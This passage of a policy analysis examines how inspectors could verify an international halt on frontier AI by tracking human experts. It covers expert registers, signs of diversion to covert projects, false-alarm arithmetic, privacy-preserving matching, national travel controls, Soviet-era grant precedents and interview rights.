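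Foundry orders are a better place to look, because a foundry needs the design to make the chip. The foundry also supplies files and rules specific to its factory that designers need to finish the layout. Scher proposes that inspectors work with the few companies that make cutting-edge chips and check either the designs or the finished products for forbidden improvements. That depends on the foundry's cooperation. TSMC might well report a suspicious Chinese order, but SMIC is partly state-owned, and if Beijing were running the covert project, it could tell SMIC to leave the order out of its records.

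Teardowns would help even less. TechInsights could examine SMIC's chip because it came in a commercial product, but a covert project would keep its chips in its own data centre.

These signs also appear at different times. A foundry order comes only after the design team has finished, but some months before any chips exist. Recruitment can come years earlier, as it did at SMIC. To detect a secret factory, inspectors should therefore track process and lithography engineers as well as machines, including engineers who have retired and those who service the equipment. Inspectors could leave most chip designers off the register and rely on checks at the foundries, so they would not have to follow a very large number of people whose secret work would look the same as their lawful jobs.

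## Registers of experts and the signs that someone has moved to secret work

The experts most worth watching are people with experience of large training runs, and the process and lithography engineers who could set up a secret chip line. The verifying side can notice that one of them has gone missing only if it knows where each is supposed to be, which a register would record.

Nobody seems to have published a full design for a register of experts. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to catch a state that breaks a deal on AI, from satellite images to checks on bank transfers, but a register isn't among them. The paper does offer a useful standard for warning signs. They should be early, appearing before the cheating state has gained much, and reliable, so that cheating is very likely to set them off. A register also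 needs signs that honest people rarely show, which is the hardest requirement to meet.

### How a register would work

The first step is to decide whom to list. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers people who used to do restricted research and people now working in "adjacent areas", and the first group is much easier to define. Whether someone worked on pretraining a large model before the agreement is a matter of record and doesn't change when they resign or retire. Deciding which areas are "adjacent" takes judgement, and the treaty lets its technical body revise the boundaries of restricted research, so people could join or leave the register without changing jobs. A rule based on past experience would also keep retired engineers on the list, which matters because the Shenzhen lithography project preferred them.

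Employers would supply the register's entries. Scher expects an agreement to make high-risk organisations declare themselves, and individuals too. A useful entry would give the person's name in its original script, their employer, field and city, and the date they started. When someone left, the employer would report where they said they were going.

To make lying harder, inspectors could borrow another of Scher's ideas and have five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation does no restricted research. The same employees could vouch for the staff list. Scher bases the idea on the American law that requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and threatens them with prison if they lie. He concedes that signed statements would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. The threat of prosecution would also be weak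 in a covert national project, because the government responsible for prosecuting false statements would have ordered them.

The verifying side has to compare the declarations with records that the employer doesn't control. Papers show who worked with whom, and on what. Patents name inventors and often their employers, but patent offices usually don't publish applications until 18 months after filing. Job profiles are more current, although people write their own and may not update them for years. A conference programme can show which city someone was in on a particular day. A contradiction, such as a patent that names a different employer from the register, deserves more attention than a gap in the records, because gaps have many innocent causes.

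Analysts would have to repeat the comparison every month or so and add newcomers to the register. DeepSeek has been adding authors so quickly that the register would soon be out of date without these updates.

When an expert's record looks inconsistent, the analyst should start with the easiest checks. They would look for a clerical error, ask the last employer, then contact the expert, and request an interview only if the answers still made no sense. They should ask for evidence they can verify. For example, TSMC would have learned more from a copy of Liang Mong-song's teaching timetable than it did from his denial.

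### Matching the names

All of this depends on knowing that the Wei Wang on a paper is the Wei Wang on the register. If analysts split one person's records in two, a researcher who is still publishing will seem to have stopped, which produces a false alarm. Merging two people's records can hide a real case, because a diverted expert will appear to be publishing normally when the papers are a namesake's.

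Chinese names make both mistakes more likely. About a fifth of people in China have the surname Wang, Li or Zhang. Papers in English usually print names without Chinese characters or tone marks, so different given names can end up with the same spelling. Some authors put the surname first, some put it last and some give only initials. The DeepSeek-V4 list includes two people named Yao Li. If one of them stopped publishing, a register that relied on spelling alone could not show which one.

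Software can do better by comparing co-authors, subjects, affiliations and email addresses. But these change when someone moves to a new job in a new field, so the software is most likely to lose track of people when inspectors most want to follow them.

Even with careful research, Johnston and Zegart were missing histories for nearly a quarter of DeepSeek's authors. That figure doesn't measure how often a match is wrong. But if a register of 10,000 people had gaps at the same rate, inspectors would have no outside check on about 2,400 of them. Employers could fix much of this if they truthfully declared an identity number for each person.

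Russian names cause trouble too. The physicist in the next case appears as Flerov in some English sources and Flyorov in others.

### Georgy Flyorov and the missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov was a Soviet nuclear physicist who, with Konstantin Petrzhak, discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. After Germany invaded in 1941, he volunteered for the army, which trained him to service military aircraft. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he followed uranium research in his spare moments and noticed that articles on the subject, which had appeared regularly in foreign publications before the war, had disappeared. He concluded that the work had become secret and that other countries were trying to build an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former supervisor Igor Kurchatov, to Sergei Kaftanov, who was in charge of science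 at the State Defence Committee, and to Stalin.

Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, but it is less clear whether his letters changed Soviet policy. Kaftanov later recalled them as one of the essential factors in the decision to start a bomb programme. However, Soviet spies had learned of the British work before Flyorov wrote. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of one Leningrad institute's part in the Soviet bomb project, write that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence had the text of a secret British report on the military use of atomic energy, and that the fate of Flyorov's original letters to the government is still unclear.

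The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* doubts that Stalin even saw Flerov's letter, and doesn't mention the missing papers. Popular versions are even less reliable. Linda Hall Library says he searched *Physical Review Letters*, which did not exist until 1958.

For much of 1942, the lack of American papers was a sign of a bomb project, but a foreign physicist who drew the same conclusion from Soviet journals would have been wrong. Soviet physicists had stopped publishing mostly because they were busy with the war. Soviet nuclear research practically stopped when the Germans invaded, and Kurchatov was called away to protect warships from magnetic mines. The second half of a major review of fission, which two Soviet physicists sent to a journal in 1941, didn't appear until 1983. According to Dyakov and Gurevich, work on the bomb got going properly only in the spring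 of 1943.

A register of fission experts would have wrongly flagged Flyorov himself. After publishing an important discovery, he left his laboratory for a military academy in a distant town, where he trained to maintain aircraft.

The missing papers also didn't show how far any country had got. If German papers had stopped appearing too, as Linda Hall Library reports, their absence was a misleading sign of progress. In 1945 Flyorov joined a Soviet mission to study the German bomb project, which found that the project hadn't advanced very far.

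### What silence means in AI

Scher writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, still systematically collects and analyses open literature, including scientific papers, as part of its inspection work, and that inspectors could readily do the same for AI. This is mostly the reverse of Flyorov's method, because analysts learn more from what scientists publish than from what they don't. They can compare a paper with what the scientist's government has declared. If the paper describes experiments at a laboratory that the government never mentioned, inspectors can ask about that laboratory.

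Scher expects this to catch people who continue their research fairly openly, perhaps because they object to the ban and want others to have their results. Staff on a covert national project would publish nothing about it, so inspectors would again have to work out what a lack of publications means.

Silence is weak evidence of secret work in AI because many experts are silent for ordinary reasons. A professor who joins a company such as Anthropic or xAI, which reveal little about their staff, may never publish again for purely commercial reasons. An engineer at a more open company might be named publicly only when it releases a major model and lists the contributors. More than a year passed between DeepSeek's V3 and V4 papers, so a year without any public trace would be normal for many of the people who worked on both.

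The agreement would make the problem worse. The draft treaty bans publishing prohibited research, and Scher's catalogue includes a rule requiring high-risk researchers to submit permitted work for review before they publish it. When those rules took effect, thousands of law-abiding researchers would stop publishing in their old field at the same time. Flyorov's inference worked because physicists had been publishing regularly and no public rule explained why they had stopped.

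After an agreement, inspectors should therefore focus more on what work former AI researchers take up next. Most would take visible jobs in medicine, finance, robotics or teaching, so someone with no visible new occupation warrants more scrutiny than someone who has only stopped publishing.

Another sign would be a vague new employer, such as a company with no product or an institute with no website. A move to a city with no obvious work in the expert's field would also be a sign, and travel records might reveal it. Neither is rare among experts who are not doing secret work, because start-ups often hide what they are building and people move for their families.

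The strongest sign is a group of former colleagues who disappear together, especially if they have the mix of skills an AI project needs. If five data specialists leave the same company in one month, the company has probably cut its data team. But a pretraining lead, two cluster engineers, a data specialist and an evaluator who all drop out of view could run a project together. They could also be founding a company, so inspectors would still have to ask what they are working on.

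### How many false alarms to expect

In this invented example, a register lists 10,000 experts, and a covert project has taken 100 of them. The sign of diversion is a year with no visible occupation. It appears in 60 per cent of the diverted experts and 5 per cent of the others, so it seems to distinguish the two groups fairly well.

The sign flags 60 of the 100 diverted experts and 5 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 495 people. Of the 555 people flagged, 11 per cent have been diverted. If the state had diverted no one, the sign would still flag 5 per cent of all 10,000 experts, or 500 people.

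The difference between 555 and 500 flags is too small to prove anything unless inspectors know the rate of innocent flags very precisely. An honest state with a rate of 5.6 per cent would produce 560 flags and look slightly more suspicious than the cheating one. Poor name matching adds more false flags. If split records made another 2 per cent of the honest experts look idle, there would be about 200 more flags, and only 8 per cent of the total would be true.

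Inspectors could require a second sign. If it had the same rates as the first and were independent of it, 36 diverted experts and about 25 honest ones would show both. That would be a large improvement, but the signs aren't really independent, because someone who joins a secretive start-up begins listing a vague employer and stops appearing in public in the same week.

Looking for clusters of flags works better, at least against a project that recruits in groups. Suppose the 10,000 experts belong to 500 teams of 20, and the project has taken ten people from each of ten teams. Inspectors look only for teams in which at least five people are flagged. An ordinary team has one flag on average and about a 0.26 per cent chance of reaching five, which means roughly one false alarm across the whole register. A team that has lost ten people has an 88 per cent chance of reaching five, so inspectors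 would find about nine of the ten affected teams.

| Rule | Flags if the state is cheating | True flags among them | Flags if the state is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 555 people | 60 | 500 people |
| Two independent signs | 61 people | 36 | 25 people |
| Five flags in a team, with ten taken from each of ten teams | 10 teams | 9 | 1 team |
| Five flags in a team, with one taken from each of 100 teams | 2 teams | 1 | 1 team |

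As the last row shows, a project can almost entirely evade the method by taking one person from each of 100 teams. Its staff would then be strangers to one another, and 100 groups of colleagues might wonder where someone went. A government that knew how inspectors searched might well accept these drawbacks.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that honest people drop out of view independently of each other. If a company closed a laboratory of 200 people, ten teams could drop out of view at once for an innocent reason. An agreement that halted frontier AI would close several such laboratories in its first months, just when a covert project would be recruiting. Inspectors would need to track where the staff of a closed laboratory went and look for any group that seemed to have stayed together.

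Even so, inspectors could properly investigate a short list of teams, whereas a list of 555 individuals, nine in ten of them innocent, would mostly lead them to ignore their own alerts.

### Who else could use the list

An accurate list of the people who can build frontier AI would be valuable to anyone who wanted to hire them. Taiwan's Supreme Court forbade Liang to reveal details of TSMC's research staff for this reason. Governments also seek out other countries' experts. At the end of the Second World War, the American and British Alsos Mission set out to capture German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them from the Soviet Union, and the United States secretly hired German rocket engineers. The Soviet mission that Flyorov joined soon learned that ten leading German scientists were already detained in England. In 1992 the United States offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former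 Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues rightly cite the American programmes as precedents for managing dangerous expertise, but the programmes also show how a state might use a register of another country's experts.

A government could misuse the list at home. Scher warns that verification without good safeguards could be used for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. In a country that already monitors its academics, the domestic agency enforcing the research ban would have an internationally approved reason to ask where they work and with whom.

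The worst possibility is that someone uses the list to choose whom to kill. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists with links to Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Israel regarded as the head of Iran's secret weapons work. Iran blamed Israel for these deaths. In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran openly, and Israeli officials said the strikes had killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. One of the dead was Fereydoon Abbasi, who had survived a bomb attack in 2010.

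Fakhrizadeh and Abbasi had both been on a public UN Security Council sanctions list since 2007. In January 2012, after the fourth killing, an Iranian diplomat told the United Nations that the killers were suspected of using the sanctions list and information from IAEA interviews. Iranian media again accused the IAEA of passing on scientists' names in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency the following month.

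No independent body has confirmed that a leak from the IAEA led to any of these deaths. The Security Council listed the two men because governments already knew what they did, and an agency able to plant a bomb on a scientist's car presumably has better sources than a UN document. But a government deciding whether to hand over the names of its best engineers will take the risk of a leak into account even without proof.

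The killings also make concealment harder to interpret. The draft treaty forbids deliberate concealment that impedes other states' own monitoring. After June 2025, a government that hid its scientists' names and workplaces could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was protecting their lives. As being on the register becomes more dangerous, more experts who have not moved to secret work will show the same signs as those who have.

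### Can a register be made safe?

The simplest way to protect the people in the register is to record less about them. Many of their names are already public on author lists, so recording a bare name adds little risk for those people, but it adds more for a cluster engineer who has never been listed as an author. The most dangerous details are those that help someone find a person, so the register should leave out home addresses and give a city instead of a building. But the register can't be both minimal and good at finding teams, because finding teams requires recording who worked with whom, which a recruiter or an assassin would also want to know.

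Another option is to give the list to a neutral body. The draft treaty would undermine this, because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, explicitly including registers, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. Each government would therefore receive the entry for every listed expert from the other country. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but such penalties don't help much when the treaty requires the body to share the list with both rivals.

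A better arrangement would let each state keep the names of its experts and give the neutral body only code numbers for people and teams. The body could still look for clusters, then ask for the names behind a suspicious one. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action made possible by a verification system, and the same rule could apply to revealing names. In the invented example, inspectors would learn the names of 200 people, in about ten teams, instead of all 10,000.

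A state might try to cheat by changing which person a code number refers to. The standard cryptographic remedy is called a commitment. The state joins each name to a long random number, runs the result through a function that is practically impossible to reverse, and hands over the output on the first day. When the state later reveals a name and its random number, the neutral body repeats the calculation and checks that the output is the same, which it would not be if the name had changed.

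Encrypted matching could also let a neutral body compare its list with an employer's payroll without either side showing the other its records. Each person's identity number is converted into another number, *h*. The neutral body raises *h* to a secret power *a*, and the employer raises the result to its own secret power *b*, which gives *h*^(*ab*). They process the payroll entries in the opposite order, which gives *h*^(*ba*), the same number, so anyone on both lists produces a match. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing each result by a very large prime number, which stops either from working backwards to the identity numbers. The neutral body learns which of its entries are missing from the payroll and nothing about the employer's other staff.

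The technique needs exact identity numbers, because "Wei Wang" and "Wang Wei" would produce unrelated results even if they referred to the same person. The monitored state issues those numbers. It could also keep a diverted engineer on a declared payroll, and the encrypted comparison would then show her as still employed there.

Encryption can protect the people on a register, but it can't ensure that the register is accurate. The verifying side would still have to look for omissions, for instance by asking a state to show that the people on published author lists were on its register. This would work for the people named on the DeepSeek-V4 paper, but not for an engineer in a military laboratory whose name has never appeared on a paper.

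## State controls on where experts may work and travel

A register depends on the monitored state for much of its information. Several governments already collect that information because they want to stop valuable technology from leaving with the people who understand it. China, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea all restrict where certain experts may work or travel, but their rules cover quite different groups of people.

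| Measure | Who it covers | What it requires | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, travel approval (2026) | Selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies | Approval before going abroad | Not reported |
| China, extension to families (September 2026) | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Approval before going abroad | Not reported |
| China, exit-ban rules (15 September 2026) | Citizens who break technology-export rules | Nothing in advance | A ban on leaving, with no fixed length |
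| United States, "US persons" rule (October 2022) | Citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the country | A licence before supporting advanced chipmaking in China | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |
| Taiwan, travel approval | People on government-funded work in core technologies, and for three years after they leave it | Approval before going to mainland China | A fine of NT$2–10 million |
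| Taiwan, National Security Act (amended 2022) | Anyone with access to trade secrets in core technologies | No unauthorised use or disclosure | 5–12 years in prison if done for a hostile foreign power |
| South Korea, industrial technology law | Holders of "national core technology" | Approval or notice before exporting it | At least three years in prison for leaking it abroad |

The first two rows rest on people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously. The others come from published law.

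### China

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese agencies had begun telling people at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. Its sources say officials pick people for their importance to the country and not just for their rank or employer (The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Beijing has for years restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives at state companies, and some AI engineers already had to report their trips, but requiring staff at private companies to get permission was unusual. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't respond to Bloomberg, and it is unclear how many people the rule covers.

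China extended the restrictions to some families in September. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), another Bloomberg report, published in The Business Times. The stated aim of both measures is to keep know-how from reaching the United States. Officials presumably included families because an executive whose children are in China has a strong reason to come back.

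The Chinese government published its exit-ban rules as State Council Order No. 841. The official Chinese text allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Bans on the order's two other grounds must last between six months and three years. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an unofficial English translation, shows that the technology ground has no time limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

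Chinese officials said that some people had left the country improperly and then illegally transferred technology, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中國出入境新規9月15日實施 涉管制技術者難出國門*. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), leaves out the regulation's technology clause, so foreign inspectors would need to read the original.

Lawyers and academics differ on how far the order goes. Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, say it creates no general system of exit approval, and that officials can't use the technology clause against someone merely because of their job or employer. If they are right, the order is not the legal basis for the travel approvals that Bloomberg described. The Business Times also treats the order and the approvals as separate.

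But officials have an older and broader power under China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013. Central departments can keep a citizen in the country if that person might endanger national security or interests, even without a violation. Song and Guan cite this provision as the foundation of the new clause but don't discuss how much broader it is. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Mark Jia argues that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily lose the procedural protections the order promises.

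Little is known about how officials will apply the order. *China Links Export Controls To Exit Bans*, a law firm's alert on Mondaq, found that the government had issued no implementing rules. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how the order is applied only from actual cases. Some of those cases may stay hidden, because officials can ban someone without telling them.

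### The United States

The main American restriction covers chipmaking but not AI research. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, introduced it in October 2022 to slow China's progress in advanced chips and the military uses of AI. It requires Americans to get a licence before supporting the development or production of chips at a Chinese factory that makes advanced ones, including logic chips at 16nm or below. Support includes delivering and servicing equipment, even if American export controls don't cover the equipment itself.

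Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. In October 2023, the bureau exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or a list of friendly countries from the rule. It kept the rest of the restriction when it tightened other chip controls in December 2024. Washington loosened its controls on AI chips in late 2025, as Lohn mentions, but that change affected what companies may sell to China, not where Americans may work.

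Experts can escape the rule by giving up their US citizenship and living outside the country. The Chinese equipment maker AMEC listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as American in earlier annual reports and as Chinese in its 2024 report. The licensing system is therefore a poor way to track the people most committed to working in China, although it shows the US government which companies still want to send staff there.

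Another American rule produces better records. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so an employer may need a licence before a Chinese engineer can work on it. A company sponsoring certain skilled-worker visas has to declare whether it needs such a licence, so American officials already collect employers' statements about what some foreign experts will work with.

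### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's main fear is that engineers will take chip technology to mainland China. In 2022 it created the crime of economic espionage involving "national core key technologies", and in December 2023 it published a first list of 22 such technologies, including chip manufacturing at 14nm and below. A related law requires people working on core technologies to get approval before visiting the mainland, but only if the government funds a large enough share of the work. Most research that TSMC funds itself would fall outside that rule. The rule also covers only travel to the mainland, so an engineer could meet a Chinese employer in Singapore without approval.

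South Korea gives companies more of the responsibility. A company that holds national core technology needs government approval to export it if the state helped pay for its development, and otherwise must notify the government. In July 2025 the maximum fine for leaking such technology abroad rose from 1.5 billion to 6.5 billion won, in addition to the prison term.

A 2022 South Korean law on strategic industries is closer to what inspectors would want. It lets companies have key employees designated as specialists and sign contracts with them, which can limit moves to foreign competitors and require specialists to disclose where they work after they leave. A company that fears a leak can also ask the government for a specialist's border records. This would have helped TSMC in 2010, when it had to rely on Liang Mong-song's own account of where he was working.

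### Why a rival learns little from these controls

All four governments designed their controls to keep technology away from foreigners, and each collects the information from its own controls. Under an agreement, that information would have to reach a rival government. Beijing's list of people who need travel approval may be the closest thing to a register of China's most important AI experts. The United States doesn't have the list, and Beijing would probably regard a request for it as espionage.

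A government could use the same powers to staff a covert project. It could start with its list of important people, then secretly stop them from leaving and restrict their families. The Manhattan Project limited where its staff could live and travel and whom they could contact. Inspectors who found that China had stopped an expert from travelling couldn't tell whether officials were guarding a company's trade secrets or had assigned the expert to secret work.

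Travel controls also make diverted experts harder to identify, because they keep other experts at home too. Suppose that 1,000 experts normally attend a conference abroad each year, and that 100 of them stop going because they have joined a covert project. If 5 per cent of the other 900 stay at home for ordinary reasons, there are 145 absentees, of whom 69 per cent are in the project. If travel controls keep 60 per cent of the 900 at home, there are 640 absentees, of whom 16 per cent are in the project. These numbers are invented, but a government with broad travel controls would get this effect without doing anything further.

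Exit bans also reduce the casual contact through which foreigners learn about a country's experts. Researchers at a conference notice who has changed jobs, who won't discuss their work and who has stopped replying to old friends. If experts rarely leave the country, foreigners have to visit them there, and the host government decides whom the visitors meet.

A rival state can still learn a little from the controls by checking its own visa records for people who used to visit often and have stopped. If many of them came from one laboratory, that would suggest that their government considers them important, though it would not show what they are doing.

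### Could a state prove what its experts are doing?

A government that wanted to reassure its rival might open its personnel controls to inspection. Harack and colleagues consider this in an appendix and divide the possible controls into processes and physical, digital and legal controls.

Personnel processes include recruitment, background checks, the chain of command and a ban on second jobs. An inspector could read the personnel files of a declared laboratory and confirm that everyone there went through the same checks. But a government can run two hiring systems and show the inspector only one. Harack and colleagues add that a government could show the inspector much about how it manages its staff and still secretly use loyalty tests and threats to influence them.

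Physical controls limit where people can be, where they may travel and whom they may meet. A log of who enters and leaves a laboratory could show that 200 known people spent most of the week inside, which would leave them less time for other work, but it would not cover a laboratory on the other side of the country.

Digital controls restrict the devices and software that people may use. They could make it hard to do restricted research on a declared laboratory's computers, but not on undeclared computers.

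Legal controls forbid staff to share certain information or require them to take certain actions, but a government running a covert project would not prosecute its own staff.

All four face the asymmetric burden of proof, because none can show that the state has no staff elsewhere. Harack and colleagues add that a complex institution such as a state can affect outcomes in many ways and usually cannot give up that capacity.

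They also discuss having AI systems watch the staff continuously. A system with enough access might be able to judge whether someone's work complied with the agreement. But it would again cover only the people the government had put forward, and its records would be very valuable to spies. The researchers doubt that such a scheme could ever give the verifying side enough information without exposing too many secrets. In a democracy, voters would also be unlikely to accept such strict limits on personal freedom.

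I think the objection is decisive against using personnel controls as proof of compliance.

This argument is weaker against using the controls to reduce the number of experts a covert project could draw on. If inspectors can confirm that 4,000 of a country's 5,000 most experienced people work full time on declared projects, a covert project has to rely on the remaining 1,000 or on people nobody has counted. The ban on second jobs matters a great deal here, because someone who works three days a week at a declared laboratory could spend the other two at a secret one.

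### What states could share

Job changes are probably the easiest information for governments to share. An employer would tell its government when a listed expert joined or left, and the government would pass on the date, the two employers and the expert's code number. Inspectors could then match departures with arrivals. If someone left a company in March and no other employer had reported hiring them by June, inspectors would ask where they had gone.

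South Korean companies can already require this information from their specialists, so the idea has a precedent. A government running a covert project could still falsely report that an expert had joined a front company. But it would then have to make the company look real, with an office, a product and colleagues who could describe the expert's work. That would take more effort than reporting nothing, and inspectors could visit the company.

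States could also share information about their exit bans. Harack and colleagues point out that treaties can forbid practices that make verification harder. The 1991 START treaty, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to broadcast data from missile test flights in a form the other side could read. An AI agreement could similarly require each state to report every travel refusal for a listed expert and give a reason. China would probably object, since secrecy is part of how its exit bans work, but it might agree to report the number of refusals each month. A sudden rise after the agreement came into force would be a reason to ask for an explanation.

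A government that feared losing its experts to recruiters might prefer to release details of their job changes late. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could commit to information cryptographically, reveal it after a delay and shorten the delay as trust grew. A six-month delay would make the data much less useful to a rival company, but it would also give a covert project a six-month head start. Harack and colleagues also warn that a committed record could be false and go undetected until much later. Inspectors would therefore need to open a few randomly chosen entries early.

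They also suggest letting states exempt some activities from scrutiny at first. For experts, this might let each government withhold the names of those in its military laboratories. The exemption would have to be small, because fifty exempt people would be a third of the 150-person covert project imagined earlier, and they would already be working in secret.

### Paying experts to stay in civilian work

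The closest precedent for managing another country's experts relied on grants. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were barely paid, and Western governments worried that Iran or North Korea would hire them. In 1992, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow.

Scientists proposed civilian projects, their own government approved the proposals, and the foreign governments chose which to fund. The centre paid participants directly for the days they recorded on timesheets, so their institutes couldn't keep the money. Its staff could also visit and audit the projects. Over about two decades, the centre spent more than $800 million on roughly 2,700 projects involving about 70,000 people, or around $11,000 per person.

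The best evidence that such grants worked comes from Ball and Gerber's *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About 20 per cent said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the question was hypothetical, and grant recipients may have differed from the rest in other ways.

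In 2001 the US General Accounting Office reported gaps in what the funders knew about the scientists. The State Department relied on the scientists' own governments to confirm their weapons experience. Many of the scientists worked on the centre's projects only part-time, and nobody monitored their other work or tracked them after a project ended. Russia still had a nuclear arsenal to maintain, so a scientist could lawfully work on warheads while also working on a Western grant.

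A similar programme run by the US Department of Energy may have helped to maintain some of the expertise it was meant to redirect. In 2007 auditors examined 97 of its projects and found that more than half of the 6,450 scientists paid through them had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at some Russian and Ukrainian institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

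An AI version would cost more per person, but two large states could afford it. Paying 5,000 former laboratory staff $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers would have earned far more before a halt, but their old jobs would no longer exist. Grants would also give inspectors a reason for regular contact with people they might otherwise lose track of, and inspectors would have grounds to look more closely at anyone who turned down easy, well-paid civilian work.

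The Moscow centre was designed to stop scientists from going to work for foreign governments. In a covert national project, the employer is the expert's own government, which can match any grant and pressure the expert. It can also end the arrangement, as Russia did. Russia announced in 2010 that it would withdraw and did so in 2015, and the centre moved to Kazakhstan. By then Russia was much richer and saw less reason to give foreigners access to its scientists.

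### What the controls cost the people they cover

Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. Governments may restrict this right by law where necessary for purposes such as national security. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the covenant, said in 1999 that stopping someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets would fail that test. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States and South Korea are both parties, and Taiwan has written it into domestic law.

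Requiring everyone on the register to get permission to travel would be hard to defend in most of the countries an agreement needs. Requiring them to report a job change is much easier to justify, since they can still take the job. It is also more useful to inspectors, who care more about where experts work than about their holiday travel.

Heavy scrutiny can also drive experts away. The US Justice Department ran its China Initiative from November 2018 to February 2022 to counter economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China. An MIT Technology Review investigation in 2021 identified 148 defendants, of whom nearly 90 per cent had Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several of the academic cases, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT.

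Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. The most worried researchers may have been the most likely to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. But Xie and colleagues also tracked actual moves through the affiliations on scientific papers, and found that departures by Chinese-born scientists rose sharply after 2018.

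The pandemic, visa problems and better-funded Chinese universities could explain part of that rise. Lohn told Congress's commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China recruit, though he didn't name the China Initiative. The initiative plausibly contributed, but nobody has shown by how much.

China's controls may have a similar effect. Bloomberg warned in May that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. Those who left would be easier for foreigners to track, while those who stayed would have less contact with the outside world.

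When American scrutiny drives away Chinese-born researchers, the lost information about them matters more to inspectors than the loss of a few skilled people. Inspectors can learn about a Chinese-born researcher at an American university from visa records, a staff page and colleagues. If suspicion drives that researcher to a Chinese company whose senior staff can't travel without approval, the United States knows less about them, and a covert Chinese project has one more potential recruit. A register that selected people by birthplace would risk driving more researchers away, so it should select people by the work they have done and apply the same rules to an American who has run a large cluster.

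## Interviews with experts by foreign or international inspectors

Inspectors who have identified relevant experts still need a right to question them. As a precedent, Scher cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which almost every state has accepted. Its Verification Annex, which explains how inspectors check chemical plants, includes such a right.

Under the annex, inspectors may interview anyone who works at the inspected site to establish relevant facts. Representatives of the inspected state sit in and can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists on the question, the team submits it in writing and the state replies instead of the employee. If a state refuses an interview or blocks an answer, inspectors may note this in the part of their report on how well it cooperated.

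These rules work better for learning what a piece of equipment does than for getting a confession. A plant engineer is unlikely to reveal a crime in front of her own government's officials. Chemical inspectors can at least check her answer against samples from the plant, but AI inspectors might have nothing to check an answer against.

### How interviews with AI and chip experts could work

The convention lets inspectors interview people at a particular site, but an AI agreement would have to let them interview particular people regardless of site, because a diverted expert would be working somewhere the inspectors don't know about. Scher would let inspectors call relevant officials for interview as well as researchers. They should also be able to call people who might notice a secret project without doing its research, such as recruiters, administrators and former colleagues of someone who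 has dropped out of view. The convention similarly lets inspectors investigating an alleged chemical attack question eyewitnesses and medical staff as well as victims.

Inspectors should give short notice of interviews. Before a chemical inspection, the state learns the site, the arrival time and the inspectors' names, but the notice doesn't have to say whom they will interview. The state must acknowledge the notice within an hour and help the team reach the site within 12 hours of entering the country. AI inspectors might name an expert in the morning and expect to meet her that afternoon. This would make it harder for a government to fly someone back from a secret site in time, though it wouldn't prevent a cover story, because a careful government would have coached its staff long before.

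An expert may speak more freely in a neutral office than at her employer's, but her government will worry about what a foreign interviewer might do there. For example, an American alone with a Chinese pretraining lead could offer her a job or try to recruit her as a spy. The draft treaty therefore lets the home state oversee interviews, but the official in the room may be the person she fears most. Baker and colleagues suggest having citizens of third countries conduct the interviews, which would reduce the risk of recruitment. An official from her government could also watch through a window without hearing the conversation.

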